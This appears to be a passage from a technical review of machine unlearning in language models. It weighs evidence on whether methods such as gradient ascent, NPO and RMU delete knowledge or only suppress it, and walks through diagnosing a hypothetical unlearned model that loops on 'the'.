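Further training can teach a model new things as well as restore what it lost. At the lower rate, all six methods ended with higher accuracy on the forget set than the original model had, so some of the final accuracy was new learning. A model can also predict many of a text's words without having memorised it. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, a model retrained without the forgotten authors still predicted about two thirds of the tokens in their answers. A return to 80% therefore shows that general language ability survived, since a brief training run could hardly teach a model English from scratch. It is weaker evidence that particular memorised passages survived.

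The failure to recover at the higher rate is hard to interpret for a different reason, because the further training sometimes lowered accuracy. After only six requests at that rate, the model unlearned with gradient ascent and retain training still had an accuracy of 77.0%, but training it on the forget set lowered this to 61.6%. The further training may have used the same high rate. If so, training at a lower rate might have recovered more accuracy in the models in the right-hand column.

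The label "reversible" also overstates the recovery in one case. Xu, Yue and colleagues apply it to NPO after six requests at the higher rate, where accuracy fell from 78.9% to 71.6% and was 71.2% after further training.

They recommend mean PCA distance as an early sign of whether a model will recover. It separated the three gradient ascent settings they compared directly, but those settings differed only in learning rate, which would have predicted recovery just as well.

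The PCA distance can also miss damage, because it depends only on average activations. CKA subtracts the average and ignores overall scale. If unlearning pulled all the activations in a layer towards their original average, shrinking every difference between them to a hundredth of its size, the PCA distance would be zero and CKA would still be 1, even though later layers would receive only a very faint signal about the context. RMU pulls activations towards a different point, so the PCA distance would be above zero, but CKA could still be high.

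A privacy score was misleading in much the same way that multiple-choice tests can be. It measures how well the model's probabilities separate forget-set text from retained text, with 50 expected from guessing. After gradient ascent at the higher rate, the score fell from 70.8 to 26.1. Further training raised it to 74.5, although the model's accuracy was only about 2%. Because the score compares two sets of probabilities, it can recover while both remain tiny.

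One experiment came close to producing damage that was both deep and targeted. Xu, Yue and colleagues combined gradient difference with a technique that updates only the most influential weights. Activations moved about three times as far on forget-set text as on retained text. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after further training on unrelated text. Accuracy on retained text fell by 14 points, so the targeting was far from perfect. Further training on unrelated text was also an easier test to pass than the main one, in which training on a tenth of the forget set restored performance.

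*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into separate features, and found that most approximate unlearning methods suppress information that remains recoverable in the intermediate layers. If so, surviving features can't distinguish the methods that cause loops from other methods.

### Counterexamples to both hypotheses

RMU is the obvious test of the middle-damage hypothesis because it deliberately scrambles a middle layer. If scrambled features meant deep damage, an RMU model should regain the unlearned knowledge slowly. Fan and colleagues found that RMU models regained it more easily than NPO models when they trained both on forget-set text. After training on unrelated tasks, however, RMU models resisted recovery more than NPO models on multiple-choice questions.

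RMU resists retraining on the forget set only weakly, which makes sense if the knowledge sits mainly in the later layers, whose weights RMU doesn't modify. A change that stops RMU from scrambling the activations could then make those layers useful again, so activations can be scrambled while the knowledge stays intact. NPO may appear resistant partly because its text is too broken to reveal any knowledge that remains. Fan and colleagues suggest this explanation for NPO's resistance to adversarial prompts.

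Gibberish can also preserve parts of the question, as it did in samples from the maximum-entropy and PINT models, so random words don't prove that the middle layers stopped representing the question.

The late-damage hypothesis is harder to support for models that loop on everything. In the ReLearn study, one version of gradient ascent with a KL penalty scored 1.00 for fluency on retained questions, with a perplexity of 1.28 and no measurable retained knowledge. Such a model could have intact features behind a severe shift at the output, or extensive damage throughout, and the loop would look the same in either case. Wang and colleagues found the greatest harm in the layers nearest the input in a gradient ascent run, which suggests that extensive damage does occur.

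### Diagnosing an imaginary model

Suppose a 32-layer model with Llama 2's vocabulary has unlearned twenty invented authors and now answers questions about them with "the the the". The first step is to run the original and unlearned models on the same three groups of prompts, using both greedy decoding and plain sampling at temperature 1. The entropies below are averages at the first token of the answer.

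| Prompts | Entropy before | Entropy after | Greedy output after | Sampled output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten questions | 0.5 bits | 12.8 bits | "the", endlessly | Unrelated words |
| Retained questions | 0.5 bits | 3.1 bits | Correct answer, then "the the the" | Broken grammar |
| Unrelated prompts | 2.4 bits | 2.5 bits | Normal | Normal |

The entropy on forgotten questions shows that the loop under greedy decoding began from a nearly flat next-token distribution, so squeezing had not concentrated the probability on "the" by the time training stopped. The entropy doesn't show where in the model the flattening arose. The final layers may have flattened a well-formed prediction, or the middle layers may have passed them no usable information.

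If the entropy had instead been 0.1 bits and both decoding rules had produced "the", the loop would have come from a concentrated distribution. Squeezing would be a likely cause after gradient ascent. Complete RMU steering could give the same result if the later layers turned the fixed activation into a concentrated distribution.

Comparing the next-token distributions for different forgotten questions shows whether information about the question still reaches the output. Suppose "the" ranks first for all of them, but the tokens just below it are occupations for a question about parents and place names for a question about a birthplace. Then that information is reaching the output, and something has placed "the" above the sensible candidates. If the whole distribution is the same for every forgotten question, the context has been lost somewhere, though this alone doesn't identify the layer.

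Normal output on unrelated prompts rules out a constant shift large enough to make the model loop everywhere, but not subtler changes. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports detectable traces of unlearning in the answers and internal representations of language models, even on prompts unrelated to the forget set. The damage to retained questions, which have the same format as the forgotten ones, suggests that the format helps trigger the loop. Rewriting retained questions as sentences to complete would test this.

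Layer readings can help locate the damage. If words about the author's family appear until layer 26, where "the" replaces them, this supports the late-damage hypothesis. If those words are missing from layer 8 onwards, damage in or before layer 8 becomes more likely, though the features may survive in a form that the reading can't convert into words. The same conversion should be used for both models, preferably the one from the original model, because otherwise a change in the final component could look like a change in every layer.

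Replacing activations gives stronger evidence. This involves running both models on the same question, copying the original model's activations at one layer into the unlearned model at every token position, and letting the remaining layers run. If copying at layer 8 restores a sensible next token, the later layers still work and the damage comes from earlier ones. If copying at layer 8 fails but copying at layer 28 succeeds, the damage is in the layers between them. A single question could mislead, so the comparison should cover many, including questions about knowledge the model was meant to retain, to check that the copying itself does no harm.

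Brief further training on harmless text comes last because it alters the model. If the model writes fluently again but still doesn't produce the authors' details, the damage to language was separable from the forgetting. If the details return too, a comparison model never trained on the authors should receive the same training, to show how much of the improvement is new learning. A failure to recover is weaker evidence than a recovery, because a lower learning rate or different text might have worked.
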